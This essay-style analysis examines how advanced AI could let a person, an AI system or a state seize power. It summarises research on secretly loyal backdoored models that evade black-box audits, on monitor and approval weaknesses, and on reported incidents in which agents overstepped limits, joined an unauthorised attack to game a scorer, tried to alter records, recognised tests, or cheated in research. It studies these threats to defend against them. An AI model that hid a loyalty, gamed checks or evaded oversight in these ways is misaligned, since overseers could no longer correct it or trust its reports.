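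Both cases count against relying heavily on the precedent argument. The Tlaxcalans and Mir Jafar could see that they were helping a dangerous newcomer, but they feared or resented someone else more. Tlaxcala kept special privileges for a long time, but Mir Jafar was among the next victims of the newcomer he had helped.

Even so, neither the Spanish nor the Company took everything. Guive notes that some Indian royal houses kept their lands until 1948. The conquerors needed farmers, weavers, soldiers and local officials, and Parliament could punish the Company for ruining a valuable province. A holder with automated workers and soldiers might need none of these people, and a singleton would have no parliament above it. Such a holder could therefore probably take more than these conquerors did.

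Guive thinks nineteenth-century Tasmania is the most plausible case of a conqueror gaining by taking everything. British settlers wanted the island for sheep and had convicts to do much of the work, so they had little use for Aboriginal labour. They killed many of the Aboriginal inhabitants in a short war, and the colonial government removed most of the survivors to a smaller island, where many died. Their descendants still live in Tasmania. Guive emphasises that the settlers found no central authority to negotiate with, but the convict labour is a closer parallel to automation. Land was the settlers' best chance of getting rich, whereas a holder that could collect solar energy in space might not need other people's land.

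## What if the holder is a person or a small group?

Cortés and the East India Company depended on their own soldiers and clerks as well as on the people they conquered. Anyone who tried to seize a country today would also need many helpers, and some of them would refuse, but a few refusals may not be enough to stop the attempt. In 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead, but the next official in line carried out the order.

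Helpers can also expose a plot before it starts. If each person who knows about it has a 2% chance of revealing it, a plot that needs 100 people has only a 13% chance of staying secret, while one that needs five has a 90% chance.

Some coups have needed very few people. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, note that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and that ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. The rest of the army did not stop them. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups are rare in mature democracies, where soldiers usually stay loyal to elected governments and expect their colleagues to do the same. Davidson and his co-authors argue that AI far more capable than today's could let a small group, or even one person, seize a stable democracy, because AI systems could do the work for which coup leaders now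 need other people.

### How AI could replace the helpers

The most open way for a person or small group to take power is to replace an institution's staff with AI systems that obey whoever runs it. This can begin without anyone planning a coup. A company might train the AI systems that do its engineering to follow any legal instruction, and decide against further ethical limits because they would slow the work. Those systems would then help with harmful requests that no law forbids, possibly including a request to make the next model favour the chief executive. An army might train its robots to obey both the law and the president without specifying which takes priority, and discover the problem only when a president gave an illegal order.

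A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, deliberately built into an AI system, to serve one person or group while appearing to work for its owner or user. Davidson and colleagues think company leaders are the most likely to try this. A chief executive could tell AI engineers to build the loyalty into the next model. That model would build it into its successor, and so on, until an army bought robots that these models had designed. In April 2025 they thought doing this unnoticed would be very difficult because it would take a lot of technical work. Automated research could do that work without any people seeing it.

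One widely used model has already favoured its owner's opinions. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of a 2026 paper by Joe Kwon and colleagues, says that in July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, consulted Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. The company said this was unintended and came from what the model knew about its own origins. If so, it wasn't a secret loyalty in the strict sense. Outsiders soon noticed the behaviour, but a model trained to hide its preference would be harder to catch.

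A few people could also keep the strongest systems for themselves. AI companies already use models internally for months before releasing them, and some staff can use versions that refuse fewer requests. As the systems become more dangerous, companies will probably let fewer employees use them, but a chief executive could demand unmonitored access. Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 one company could run AI systems equivalent to between 5 million and 50 billion human workers, if each system used computing power as efficiently as a human brain. The range is wide because nobody knows how much computation a brain does, but even the low end would give one person the equivalent of a quarter of the world's full-time researchers, who number about 20 million.

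Each of these advantages can help someone gain the others. A person with exclusive access to the best AI could use it to design a secret loyalty that auditors with weaker AI would miss. The secretly loyal systems could then give rivals bad advice, and could perform poorly in tests so that outsiders underestimate them.

### Routes to power in one country

If military robots put a president's orders above the law, the president could order a coup. If they were secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, that person could do the same. Davidson and colleagues also consider an attacker who hacks the robots. This would be easier if one company's AI had designed most of the army's software, because many weapons might then share the same flaw. Controlling a few units might be enough if the others were out of action.

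A company could instead build its own force. In one scenario, a government tries to break up a huge manufacturing company, and the chief executive has the company's robots make swarms of tiny drones to disable key officials. Corrow's founder gained a similar hold over her government by selling it air defences. Drones to capture one city would take far less construction than the satellites and interceptors needed against a nuclear rival. The government could still intervene, though, while the company was building its factories.

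AI could also help people seize power by older methods. A president with exclusive access to expert AI strategists might win large majorities, use cheap AI labour to enforce neglected laws against opponents, and replace the civil servants who run elections. Army officers might take over an AI system that advises commanders and have it tell all of them at once that a coup has already succeeded. This could work because soldiers often decide whether to resist by guessing what other soldiers will do.

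All of these scenarios are invented. Hacking an army or secretly building one requires a very large lead over everybody else. Gradually removing the checks on a president requires much less new technology, and it has happened without AI in Venezuela, Hungary and Poland. But Polish voters removed their governing party in 2023, so people can sometimes reverse the process while elections still count. A president with AI officials and AI police might be harder to remove.

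### Losing the objectors without a plot

The competitive cost-cutting that Kulveit and colleagues describe could also remove many of the people who would object to a coup. Human engineers slow down the AI systems that work with them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that its Claude models spend around 80% of session time waiting for human input, so sessions would take about a fifth as long without the waiting.

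According to Pistillo and colleagues, company leaders would probably be among the last to be replaced, since they still approve the major decisions. If the staff below them were replaced, influence over the company would pass to a few people, even if none of them had wanted it. Directors, regulators and journalists would lose influence too, because they often learn what a company is doing from its employees. If AI systems wrote the incident reports and answered the auditors' questions, the leaders could control most of what outsiders heard.

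A small group is also easier for others to capture. A politician who wanted to control an AI company today would have to keep hundreds of skilled people working for him, and they could resign. If the company were fully automated, he might have to threaten or bribe only three or four people. So the person who ended up in charge might not be the leader who automated the company.

Automation could instead widen oversight. It makes each employee more productive, so a company might hire more people for a while, as leading AI companies did between 2023 and 2025. Some employees could move from writing code to checking it. AI systems could also examine far more of a company's decisions than human auditors have time to. A leader might keep a large staff out of self-interest, because dismissing all the witnesses would make the leader easier to overthrow.

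So far, AI has taken over much of the checking as well as the work. At Anthropic, AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 records of AI agents' work a week. Other AI systems filter and summarise the results, and people read about 50 of the records. This may be a sensible way to find accidents, but it is much weaker protection against a leader who can change what the monitors look for. AI auditors would widen oversight only if they reported to people the leader could not dismiss.

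### From one country to the world

A coup in a country without advanced AI would produce another dictatorship, but other states would still be stronger. Davidson and colleagues think a coup could lead to control of the world if it happened in the country leading in AI and AI progressed very quickly. The usurper could then try to stop other countries from developing powerful AI, outgrow them, or build weapons that overcame their nuclear deterrents.

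The country's lead would have to survive the coup. Foreign suppliers might stop selling it chips and machines, and allies might leave the trading bloc it needed to outgrow everyone else. Rival governments that had tolerated an elected leader might disperse their missiles as soon as the coup began.

A quiet takeover would cause less alarm. If a chief executive secretly controlled the systems that advised ministers and ran the army, elections and speeches could continue as before, and foreign governments might see no reason to respond. Allied armies could also buy products with the same secret loyalties. But a nuclear rival would be unlikely to buy its weapons software from the leading country's main AI company, so the usurper would still have to hack, disarm or come to terms with that rival.

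Other states could also decide to leave the usurper alone. Davidson and colleagues mention possible treaties in which each side agrees not to interfere with the other. This would not produce a singleton, but people in the usurper's country might remain under his rule indefinitely, because automated police would not defect or grow old.

### Rules for governments and for models

Many of the proposed safeguards would be controlled by the people they are meant to restrain. Davidson and colleagues think the safeguards are still worth having, because many usurpers would be opportunists. A president who never commands an obedient robot army may never consider a coup. Leaders also have a selfish reason to accept limits early, while none of them knows who will be able to seize power.

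Rules on legitimate use would bar governments from using AI to benefit a party or a person, and would give honest officials a clear reason to object to such use. The rules would be harder to discard in a contract or a law than in a policy, because a government can ignore its own policy but needs the AI company's agreement to change a contract and usually needs a legislature to repeal a law. Davidson and colleagues suggest that no individual should command enough military AI to carry out a coup, and that armies should use AI from several companies. Buying from several contractors would give little protection if all of them used the same company's AI to design their weapons.

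Developers also publish rules for how a model should behave and train the model to follow them. A model that refused to plan a coup, or to build a secret loyalty into its successor, could replace some of the human refusals lost to automation, although a model that can refuse its owner is also harder to correct. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, forbids the model to help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control of society, even if the request comes from Anthropic. But the constitution covers the company's general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges that some specialised models may not fit it.

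A determined user might get around such a rule by splitting the work into harmless-looking tasks or giving the model false news about who had won an election. During a real constitutional crisis, the model might be unable to determine which side was acting lawfully. The company's leaders could also retrain it or use a version without the rule. Outsiders can test whether a model refuses obvious requests for help with a coup, but those tests don't show how other versions inside the company behave.

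### Can auditors find a secret loyalty?

An audit for secret loyalties is meant to catch a model that only appears to follow its rules. Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested such audits in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They gave three sizes of the open model Qwen-2.5 a hidden loyalty to one politician. If a user held extreme views and might act on them in a way that helped this politician, the model encouraged violence or sabotage. Otherwise it behaved like an ordinary assistant. The loyalty appeared in about 70% of the test conversations designed to trigger it, and in at most 1% of those about other politicians.

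The auditors could question the models but not see their training data or internal workings. They tried five methods, such as asking directly or writing the start of an answer and letting the model finish it, with 30 attempts per method on each model. They found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, or when they knew what triggered it. When they knew which politician it favoured, they succeeded in 0–17% of attempts, depending on the model and the method.

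An automated auditor held 20 longer conversations with each model at each level of knowledge. It could not reliably tell the loyal models from ordinary ones until it was told both the politician and the trigger. Even then, the smallest ordinary model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor could have mistaken an ordinary model for a loyal one.

Real auditors would rarely know whom to suspect. Testing every combination of 50 people and 100 possible triggers, with 20 conversations for each, would take 100,000 conversations. The auditors would still miss any trigger that was not on their list.

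Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate 100 random conversations from each of several training sets on a scale from 1 to 5. The table shows how many received the highest rating and how many of those came from the planted material.

| Share of the data that was planted | Planted conversations expected among 100 | Conversations rated 5 | Planted conversations among those rated 5 |
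|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 12 or 13 | 7 | 5 |
| 6.25% | about 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3.125% | about 3 | 3 | 1 |

The check probably missed half or more of the planted conversations, but finding one might be enough to start an investigation. False alarms are a bigger problem, because about 2% of the ordinary conversations also received the top rating. At that rate, a set of a million conversations would include some 20,000 innocent ones to investigate. These samples are tiny, so the true rates could be quite different. An attacker might also use training data that looks harmless, and *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites experiments in which such data passed on hidden traits.

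An earlier experiment also supports giving auditors more access. Davidson and colleagues report that every team with access to a model's training data found its hidden objective, while a team that could only talk to the model did not. Examining a model's internal workings may help too. The UK's AI Security Institute tried to detect models that deliberately performed badly in tests. Methods that examine internal workings showed promise but were easily confused, and the institute found no "silver bullet".

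None of this shows that anyone could hide a loyalty strong enough to carry out a coup. Encouraging a few extremists is much easier than planning for years and choosing the right moment to act. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* estimates that auditors who can only question a model could probably catch a secret loyalty today, but warns that this may change as models get better at keeping secrets. That is more optimistic than Lamerton and Roger's results, though the two may be about different kinds of loyalty. Auditors have more chances to notice a loyalty that influences many decisions than one that appears only in rare conversations.

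A company's leaders could defeat an audit by withholding data or by giving the auditors a different model. They could also supply the AI that does the auditing, which might share the audited model's loyalty. Outside auditors would need their own tools and a way to confirm that the model they tested was the one in use.

### Security that binds the boss

Most security plans are designed to stop spies and disgruntled employees. *AI Integrity* (2026), for instance, describes an insider as someone with legitimate but limited access who risks criminal prosecution. A chief executive can give herself more access and may control the team that would report her. Davidson and colleagues therefore want security measures to cover the most senior people too.

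One such measure is to have different teams write the model's rules, prepare its training data and train it. Several people would review each change to the code, making it harder for one person to insert a secret loyalty. After training, the company could compute a digital fingerprint of the model and store copies in several places. Anyone could then detect later changes by recomputing the fingerprint, but a match would not show that the original model had no secret loyalty.

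These are established practices in computer security, but an executive could abolish them at her own company unless someone outside it had to agree. AI companies have not always kept even ordinary monitoring on. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring disabled, and that Anthropic acknowledges there are simple ways to disable its own.

Requiring several people to approve a sensitive use, such as running a model without its usual refusals, would stop a leader from acting alone, but the protection depends heavily on who appoints the approvers. If three independent people each had a 20% chance of approving an improper request, all three would approve it only 0.8% of the time. If the leader chose three friends who each had an 80% chance, the request would pass 51% of the time.

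Approvers also have to understand what they are signing. Senior staff still authorise large training runs and releases, but they increasingly rely on AI systems to explain the choice. Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flawed proposals to see whether people reject them, much as American airport security projects images of fake weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Testers have run similar checks on AI monitors, but no company has published such a test of its human reviewers.

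Approval and review also take time. In one incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an AI agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began looking three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. That response might be fast enough to catch a loyalty being trained into an AI over months, but it would be too slow to stop robots already surrounding a parliament, so the order would need approval before anyone could give it.

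### Witnesses and rivals

Whistleblower protection makes it safer for employees to report a plot. In January 2026, California introduced some protection for AI company staff who report catastrophic risks. But a leader who can't legally punish employees for reporting a plot can still hide it from them, or replace them before there is anything to report. The protection therefore becomes less effective as automation proceeds, unless companies keep enough people who can see what is happening.

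AI systems could also report plots. Davidson and colleagues suggest configuring them to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. A leader plotting a coup would then face some of the risk of exposure that comes with recruiting human helpers. But he could remove the feature or use a secretly loyal model that lacked it, and people would learn to ignore the warnings if false alarms were frequent.

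Outsiders can't act on a warning if they can't check it. Pistillo and colleagues describe the most extensive independent assessment of an AI company so far. Most of the decisive evidence was redacted from the published version, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through. A company may have good commercial reasons for secrecy, but a usurper could give the same reasons.

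Sharing access to the best AI would prevent any one person from having it alone. Davidson and colleagues propose sharing different abilities with different groups. Strategic advice could go to the public, or at least to all political parties. Tools for finding software flaws would go first to the people who protect important systems, and several government bodies would oversee weapons research. Auditors and employees would have access to the AI that does AI research, so that nobody could use it to hide a loyalty in an AI system that these auditors and employees couldn't detect.

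Companies already share access when they sell their models, but usually after a delay. That delay would matter more if AI research sped up. A leader could also withhold the newest model, or a government could classify it. Faster sharing would give dangerous tools to more people who might misuse them. Davidson and colleagues accept some of that risk because they consider exclusive access by one person especially dangerous.

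### Would the usurper stay in charge?

A usurper who no longer depended on people would depend on AI systems, which might not obey him for long. Davidson and colleagues accept that a coup could succeed for a while and then fail when the AI systems that carried it out took power themselves. They think few people would attempt a coup with obviously disobedient AI. The danger comes from AI that seems loyal until it no longer needs the usurper.

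Pistillo and colleagues, writing about accidents rather than coups, describe how this could happen. An AI system with goals its developers did not intend could influence the training of its successors and sabotage the tests that would reveal the problem. Each new generation could then become more capable while remaining just as disloyal. Standard tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave.

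Secrecy would make this danger worse for the usurper. To hide his plans, he would have to switch off logs, keep auditors away and get rid of the researchers who understood the systems, who might have been the only people able to warn him that his AI was deceiving him. He would also have asked for systems that were very good at hiding whom they served, and he would have no independent way to check that they served him.

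The risk of being overthrown by their own AI systems ought to discourage careful leaders, but it offers everyone else limited protection. If nine leaders understood the risk and held back, a tenth who underestimated it could still go ahead. If his AI systems later overthrew him, they would already control an automated army and might have no reason to give back what he had taken.

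## What if the holder is an AI system?

An AI system could become the holder even if no person had seized power or planned to. It might work for an ordinary company or government and end up controlling the research, factories and weapons itself. Researchers call this an AI takeover. It is an extreme case of misalignment, which *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses to mean AI systems pursuing goals that people did not intend. In misuse, by contrast, a person intends the harm and the AI may work exactly as designed.

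### The argument for an AI takeover

The usual argument has four steps:

1. AI systems do most research, including the design of later AI systems.
2. Some of these systems have aims that their developers did not intend.
3. Power would help the systems achieve those aims.
4. People trust the systems with enough machines, money or authority to seize power, and notice too late to stop them.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that evidence for one step does not establish the rest. If each of the four steps had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument would have a 41% chance of being true. At 50% per step, the chance would be 6%.

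AI agents already do a lot of engineering at AI companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating opponents, all of which a takeover would probably require.

Unintended aims could arise because developers train AI systems on what they can measure. If a system earns a reward whenever its program passes some tests, it may learn to pass the tests without learning to write good programs. Grey and Segerie also describe a "treacherous turn", in which a system seems to share its developers' goals during training and reveals different ones when it is powerful enough to act on them. But a system that cheats on a test might have only a bad habit, not an aim that lasts after the test ends, and developers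 can often train away a habit they know about.

Whether seizing power would help an AI system depends on its aim. Suppose a system has to design a better battery and has a 90% chance of succeeding with the computers it already has. Seizing more computers would raise that to 99%, but there is a 20% chance that someone would catch it and shut it down. Its overall chance of success would fall to 79%, so it should leave the other computers alone. Now suppose its aim is to have as much computing power as possible, and a takeover would give it a thousand times what it has. Even a 1% chance of taking over would then be worth ten times its present holdings. Power would be useful for many aims, but it doesn't follow that every capable AI system would seek it.

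People decide how much to entrust to AI systems, though competition pushes companies to hand over more. Lermen adds that people who watch an automated process succeed a few times tend to stop checking it. In early 2026 METR studied the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months, though even those would be a long way from ruling a country.

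### How an AI holder would differ from a human one

A dictator's subjects can hope to outlive him, but an AI system need not age. It could also run as thousands of copies, so destroying one data centre might not remove it.

Copies might also be better at keeping secrets. Among 100 human plotters who each had a 2% chance of talking, someone would probably talk. If 100 copies of one model had the same 2% chance but always made the same choice, their plot would stay secret 98% of the time. Making the same choice could also work against a takeover, because if one copy refused to take part, they all would.

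In practice, copies of an AI system see different information and don't always agree. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that worked together without permission in July. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to help the group, which a coup leader could not count on human helpers to do. But the agents also had conflicts and did not always coordinate well.

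An AI holder might not need living people. A human ruler needs food and breathable air, and probably wants some company, whereas an AI system needs chips, electricity and cooling. If robots could provide these, the system could cover farmland with solar panels without losing anything it needed.

An AI system would start in a much weaker position than a president or a chief executive. It would have no army or property, and courts would not enforce its contracts unless lawmakers gave AI systems legal rights. Someone else would own its computers and could cut the power. Until robots could build and repair data centres, it would depend on people and would have to pay, threaten or deceive them. It might also work through a human leader who wrongly believed he was in charge, and outsiders would then struggle to tell who had taken over.

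Owning the hardware does not guarantee control of it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said in November 2026 that escaped agents had taken over a large part of OpenAI's computing infrastructure (Hindustan Times, *‘Significant loss of control’*). Wijk and colleagues confirm that agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, but their investigation did not cover what happened there after 13 July.

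### What AI agents have already done

There is now plenty of evidence that AI agents exceed their instructions. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely acted deceptively or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab* that agents from both companies took unauthorised actions in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute.

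About 700 of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how an automated scorer would grade their test. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI systems to analyse more than a thousand very long records. They say these systems were often unreliable. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. Under their agreement with OpenAI, they did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done anything worse.

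In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). The company rated two of them critical but had taken months to discover them. In November it reported that an agent had written programs to copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI suspected, but was not sure, that this behaviour was an unintended result of safety training meant to make its models resist malicious instructions.

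OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in the company's own tests, the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and tended to go beyond what users had authorised. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task. OpenAI's head of safety systems said it was difficult to train an agent to push through obstacles while staying within its permitted limits.

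The evidence on the model before it, GPT-6 Astra, is mixed. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. But in the AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised cyberattacks in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute tested the model without OpenAI's standard safeguards, and the model may have behaved differently if it realised it was in a simulation. Both results could be right, because a model can improve on average while getting worse in one dangerous situation.

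### Breaking rules or seeking lasting power?

Almost all of these agents seem to have broken rules to complete a task. An agent that wanted lasting power would try to keep its gains after the task ended, for example by securing computers that nobody could take back. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power. The agents that Wijk and colleagues saw trying to alter their own records meant to fool the automated scorer and gave no sign of wanting to fool people.

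This difference may matter less as tasks get longer. An agent with a two-hour task has no use for power next year. An agent told to make a company the world leader in batteries over ten years might gather money, computers and influential allies because they would help it succeed. If it also treated the limits people set on it as obstacles, people might find it as hard to remove as an agent that had wanted power from the start.

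A system that did want lasting power might hide this until it could win, so its good behaviour while weak would be poor evidence of its aims. But researchers may also be able to read its reasoning. METR found that the most advanced models reasoned in ordinary language on hard tasks, which gave monitors a good chance of noticing a long-term plan. That advantage may be shrinking, as eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model did better on alignment tests than its predecessor but that its written reasoning was harder to monitor.

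### Can training remove unintended aims?

Developers use alignment training to try to give an AI system the aims and limits they intend. If AI speeds up other research, alignment research will have to keep pace, so several companies hope to automate it as well.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested how well AI agents can now fix ten known alignment problems, including deception, giving in to a user's false beliefs, and taking harmful or covert actions for needless advantage. For each problem, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried them on a small open model. Each attempt used one chip for about 30 minutes, and the agents could keep trying for up to 48 hours.

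Chen and colleagues scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed. Raising a model from 60% to 80% on a test, for example, would close half the gap. They combined three to five tests for each problem using a geometric mean, which is zero if any test shows no improvement, so an agent could not succeed by fixing one test and ignoring the others. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

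The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also improved results on tests the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. For seven of the problems, Chen and colleagues collected ideas from 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was chosen from roughly 150 attempts.

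In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 training examples, it raised the model's alignment score to 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. So a weaker AI system might be able to help align a stronger one, at least for problems that researchers already know how to measure.

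Whether alignment can be scored matters a lot for the takeover argument. Lermen argues that automation will speed up capability research more than alignment research, because it is easier to score a program than honesty or willingness to accept correction. Chen and colleagues show that agents can make quick progress on alignment when a score exists. But the model they used to study power-seeking was far too weak to seize power, and they did not check whether the improvements would survive extensive further training. They also warn that harder problems may appear only when an AI system works for days at a time, which would make each experiment much slower.

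Chen and colleagues also found cheating by the automated researchers in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. None of the methods they reported came from those attempts. The automated researchers and the monitors that looked for cheating all ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so they could have shared a blind spot. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the automated researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

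Tests are also less informative if the model knows it is being tested. Lermen cites Anthropic's system card (a safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The model mentioned being in a test in about 1% of the records, but its internal workings showed signs that it recognised a test in 29%. When researchers suppressed this recognition, misaligned behaviour rose modestly. Alignment tests therefore probably make models look somewhat better than they are, though this result does not suggest that the model behaved well only because it recognised the tests.

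### Testing and limits before giving authority

Independent evaluators could test an AI system before anyone gives it control of money, weapons or research. METR's access to unreleased models shows that companies will sometimes allow this. But METR has said that a full investigation of a serious incident, including its causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder. If the level of AI research doubled every half month, then by the end of a two-month investigation the newest system would be sixteen times as advanced as the one investigated.

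OpenAI's decision to shelve the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra is a useful example of a company acting on bad test results. But a company that shelves a public release can still use the model internally, where automated research would take place. OpenAI has also paused internal work. After the July incident, it stopped some training for two weeks and held back a large training run until 28 August, by which time it had set new safety and security requirements. It later paused training and tool use for its most capable systems because of another incident. OpenAI decided for itself when to end the August pause, and a company that feared losing its lead might have resumed sooner.

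Limits on what AI systems can use and decide would help even if the systems had the wrong aims. A company could cap an agent's spending, keep it off the internet, and require human approval before it changed its own permissions. Telling an agent to respect a limit is not enough, because in the AI Security Institute's simulations, GPT-6 Astra sometimes reasoned that an action was forbidden and took it anyway. Physical and technical barriers are better, although the July agents got past some of them.

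Limits also have to apply to groups of agents. If each agent may spend $100, 1,200 agents could pool their budgets and spend $120,000. Agents could also combine their authority. One might order parts, another approve payments and a third control deliveries, and together they could build something that none of them had permission to build.

Tight limits make AI less useful, so companies will be tempted to relax them as agents prove reliable. That may be reasonable for booking travel, but when agents control weapons or train new AI systems, a long record of good behaviour on small decisions is weak evidence of what they would do if they could take over.

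### Checking AI-designed successors

An AI system designed by another AI may be the hardest kind to check. If each new generation had a 1% chance of acquiring a dangerous aim that nobody noticed, there would be an 18% chance of this happening at least once in 20 generations. At the usual pace of research, people might find the problem before the next generation arrived, but automated research could produce several generations in the time it took to investigate one.

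Developers could ask an older, well-tested model to examine each new one. This is safer than letting the new model's designer approve its own work, but the older model may not understand a design much more advanced than itself. Models from several companies would be less likely to share a flaw, though those companies often use similar data and methods. Lermen also points out that people would need a trustworthy AI overseer to supervise alignment research, but building one is a goal of that research.

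Some design rules could make successors easier to check. Chen and colleagues made their agents describe each method before seeing its result, and a monitor compared the description with the code. A company could demand similar records for every change to a successor. It could also refuse designs that reason in a form people can't read, even if they are more efficient. Lermen fears that an automated researcher would choose such a design if told only to improve performance.

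The company should also keep the previous generation ready to use. Today developers can go back to an older model, retrain the new one or pause. A sufficiently powerful system might prevent all three, so checking the successor is much more useful before it gets access to factories or its own training than afterwards.

### Obedience and refusal

Making AI systems more obedient reduces the risk that they will take over, but it also makes them more useful to a human usurper. A perfectly obedient system would help a chief executive overthrow the government. She would not need to give the strongest systems a secret loyalty to her if they openly did whatever she asked.

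A system that refuses on its own judgement creates a different problem. Suppose engineers discover that it is wrong about what counts as a coup and decide to retrain it. As far as it can tell, they might be usurpers trying to remove its objections. If it resists whenever it suspects this, honest engineers may be unable to correct it.

| How the AI system behaves | If a usurper orders a coup | If engineers find a flaw in its judgement |
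|---|---|---|
| Obeys every order | It helps | They can retrain it |
| Refuses some orders but accepts retraining | It refuses until the usurper retrains it | They can retrain it |
| Refuses some orders and resists retraining | It keeps refusing | It may stop them |

The middle option seems best while people cannot verify an AI system's aims. But the usurper could still get around the system's refusal by retraining it, so retraining would also need approval from people the usurper could not dismiss. That requirement would help against both dangers.

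Refusals could also be limited to a few clear cases, such as orders to help arrest a parliament. This would give the system less room to act on strange moral views, but a usurper could look for orders just outside the list. A system might also fail to act on its own judgement. The agents in the July incident had already judged the attack to be unethical, so better judgement alone would not have stopped them.

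Audits, records and outside monitoring help against both human and AI takeovers. Other measures involve a trade-off. For instance, restricting the strongest systems to a few trusted people might make it harder for those systems to escape, but would give those people more power over everyone else.

### Would AI rule be worse than human rule?

People who worry about both human and AI dictators disagree about which would be worse. Some think an AI would be worse because its aims might have nothing to do with anything people value. A human dictator would probably keep some people alive and might care about his family, his country or his reputation. An AI system could be indifferent to all of these and use the land and energy that people need to survive. It could also keep its aims unchanged for as long as its computers lasted, whereas a human dynasty might produce a kinder heir.

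An AI takeover would not necessarily kill everyone. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* treats extinction and permanent loss of control as separate outcomes. An AI system that had learned most of what its developers wanted might treat people reasonably well but refuse to ever return power to them.

A human ruler might be worse than an AI system because of the kind of person likely to attempt a takeover. Someone willing to overthrow a government and dispossess the world has already shown little respect for other people, and might also be vengeful or cruel. An AI system that was merely indifferent would have no reason to make people suffer for its own satisfaction. Automated police could also go on enforcing a human ruler's wishes after his death.

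AI rule is probably worse than human rule if the system's aims are very far from human ones, because there might be no people left to benefit from a later change. If its aims are close to what its developers intended, a cruel human ruler could easily be worse. Nobody can yet say which kind of AI system would be more likely to take over.

A human takeover could make an AI takeover more likely, though some people argue that it could be the lesser evil if it prevented one. The usurper might end the race between companies in his own country and slow AI development. But he would probably have removed the people who could check his AI systems, and he might still be racing foreign rivals.

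How bad an AI takeover would be compared with a human one affects which safeguards are worth having. Suppose that training AI systems to resist their leaders would cut the chance of a human takeover by five percentage points and raise the chance of an AI takeover by one. The training would be worthwhile if the two outcomes were equally bad, but not if AI rule were ten times worse, because the added point of AI risk would then outweigh the five-point cut in human risk.

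## What if the holder is a state or an alliance?

A state already has an army, courts, police and the power to tax, while a chief executive or an AI system would have to build, buy or seize an army before ruling anyone. If automated research gave a government a large enough lead, it could hand the results to its forces and order them to act. It would not have to overthrow anyone at home, and many of its citizens might support it.

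Private companies currently lead AI research, but governments can buy their systems or take control of them. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, add that foreign governments may think a company is closer to its own government than it is. When Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo surpassed all human players of the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power.

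An alliance could also hold a lead. Its members might restrain one another if they all had to agree before using the technology. But if the strongest member controlled the AI systems, the others could end up as vulnerable to coercion as any outsider.

The leader may use its advantage to dominate other countries, and rivals who expect this may attack before it can. Even a government with no plans for conquest could therefore provoke a war by getting too far ahead.

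### How a coming shift in power can cause war

A state starts a preventive war because it expects a rival to become much stronger. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Robert Powell explained how this can happen even when both sides know everything about each other's strength and aims. They could agree on a division that leaves both better off than fighting, but the rising side cannot bind itself to honour the agreement once it is strong.

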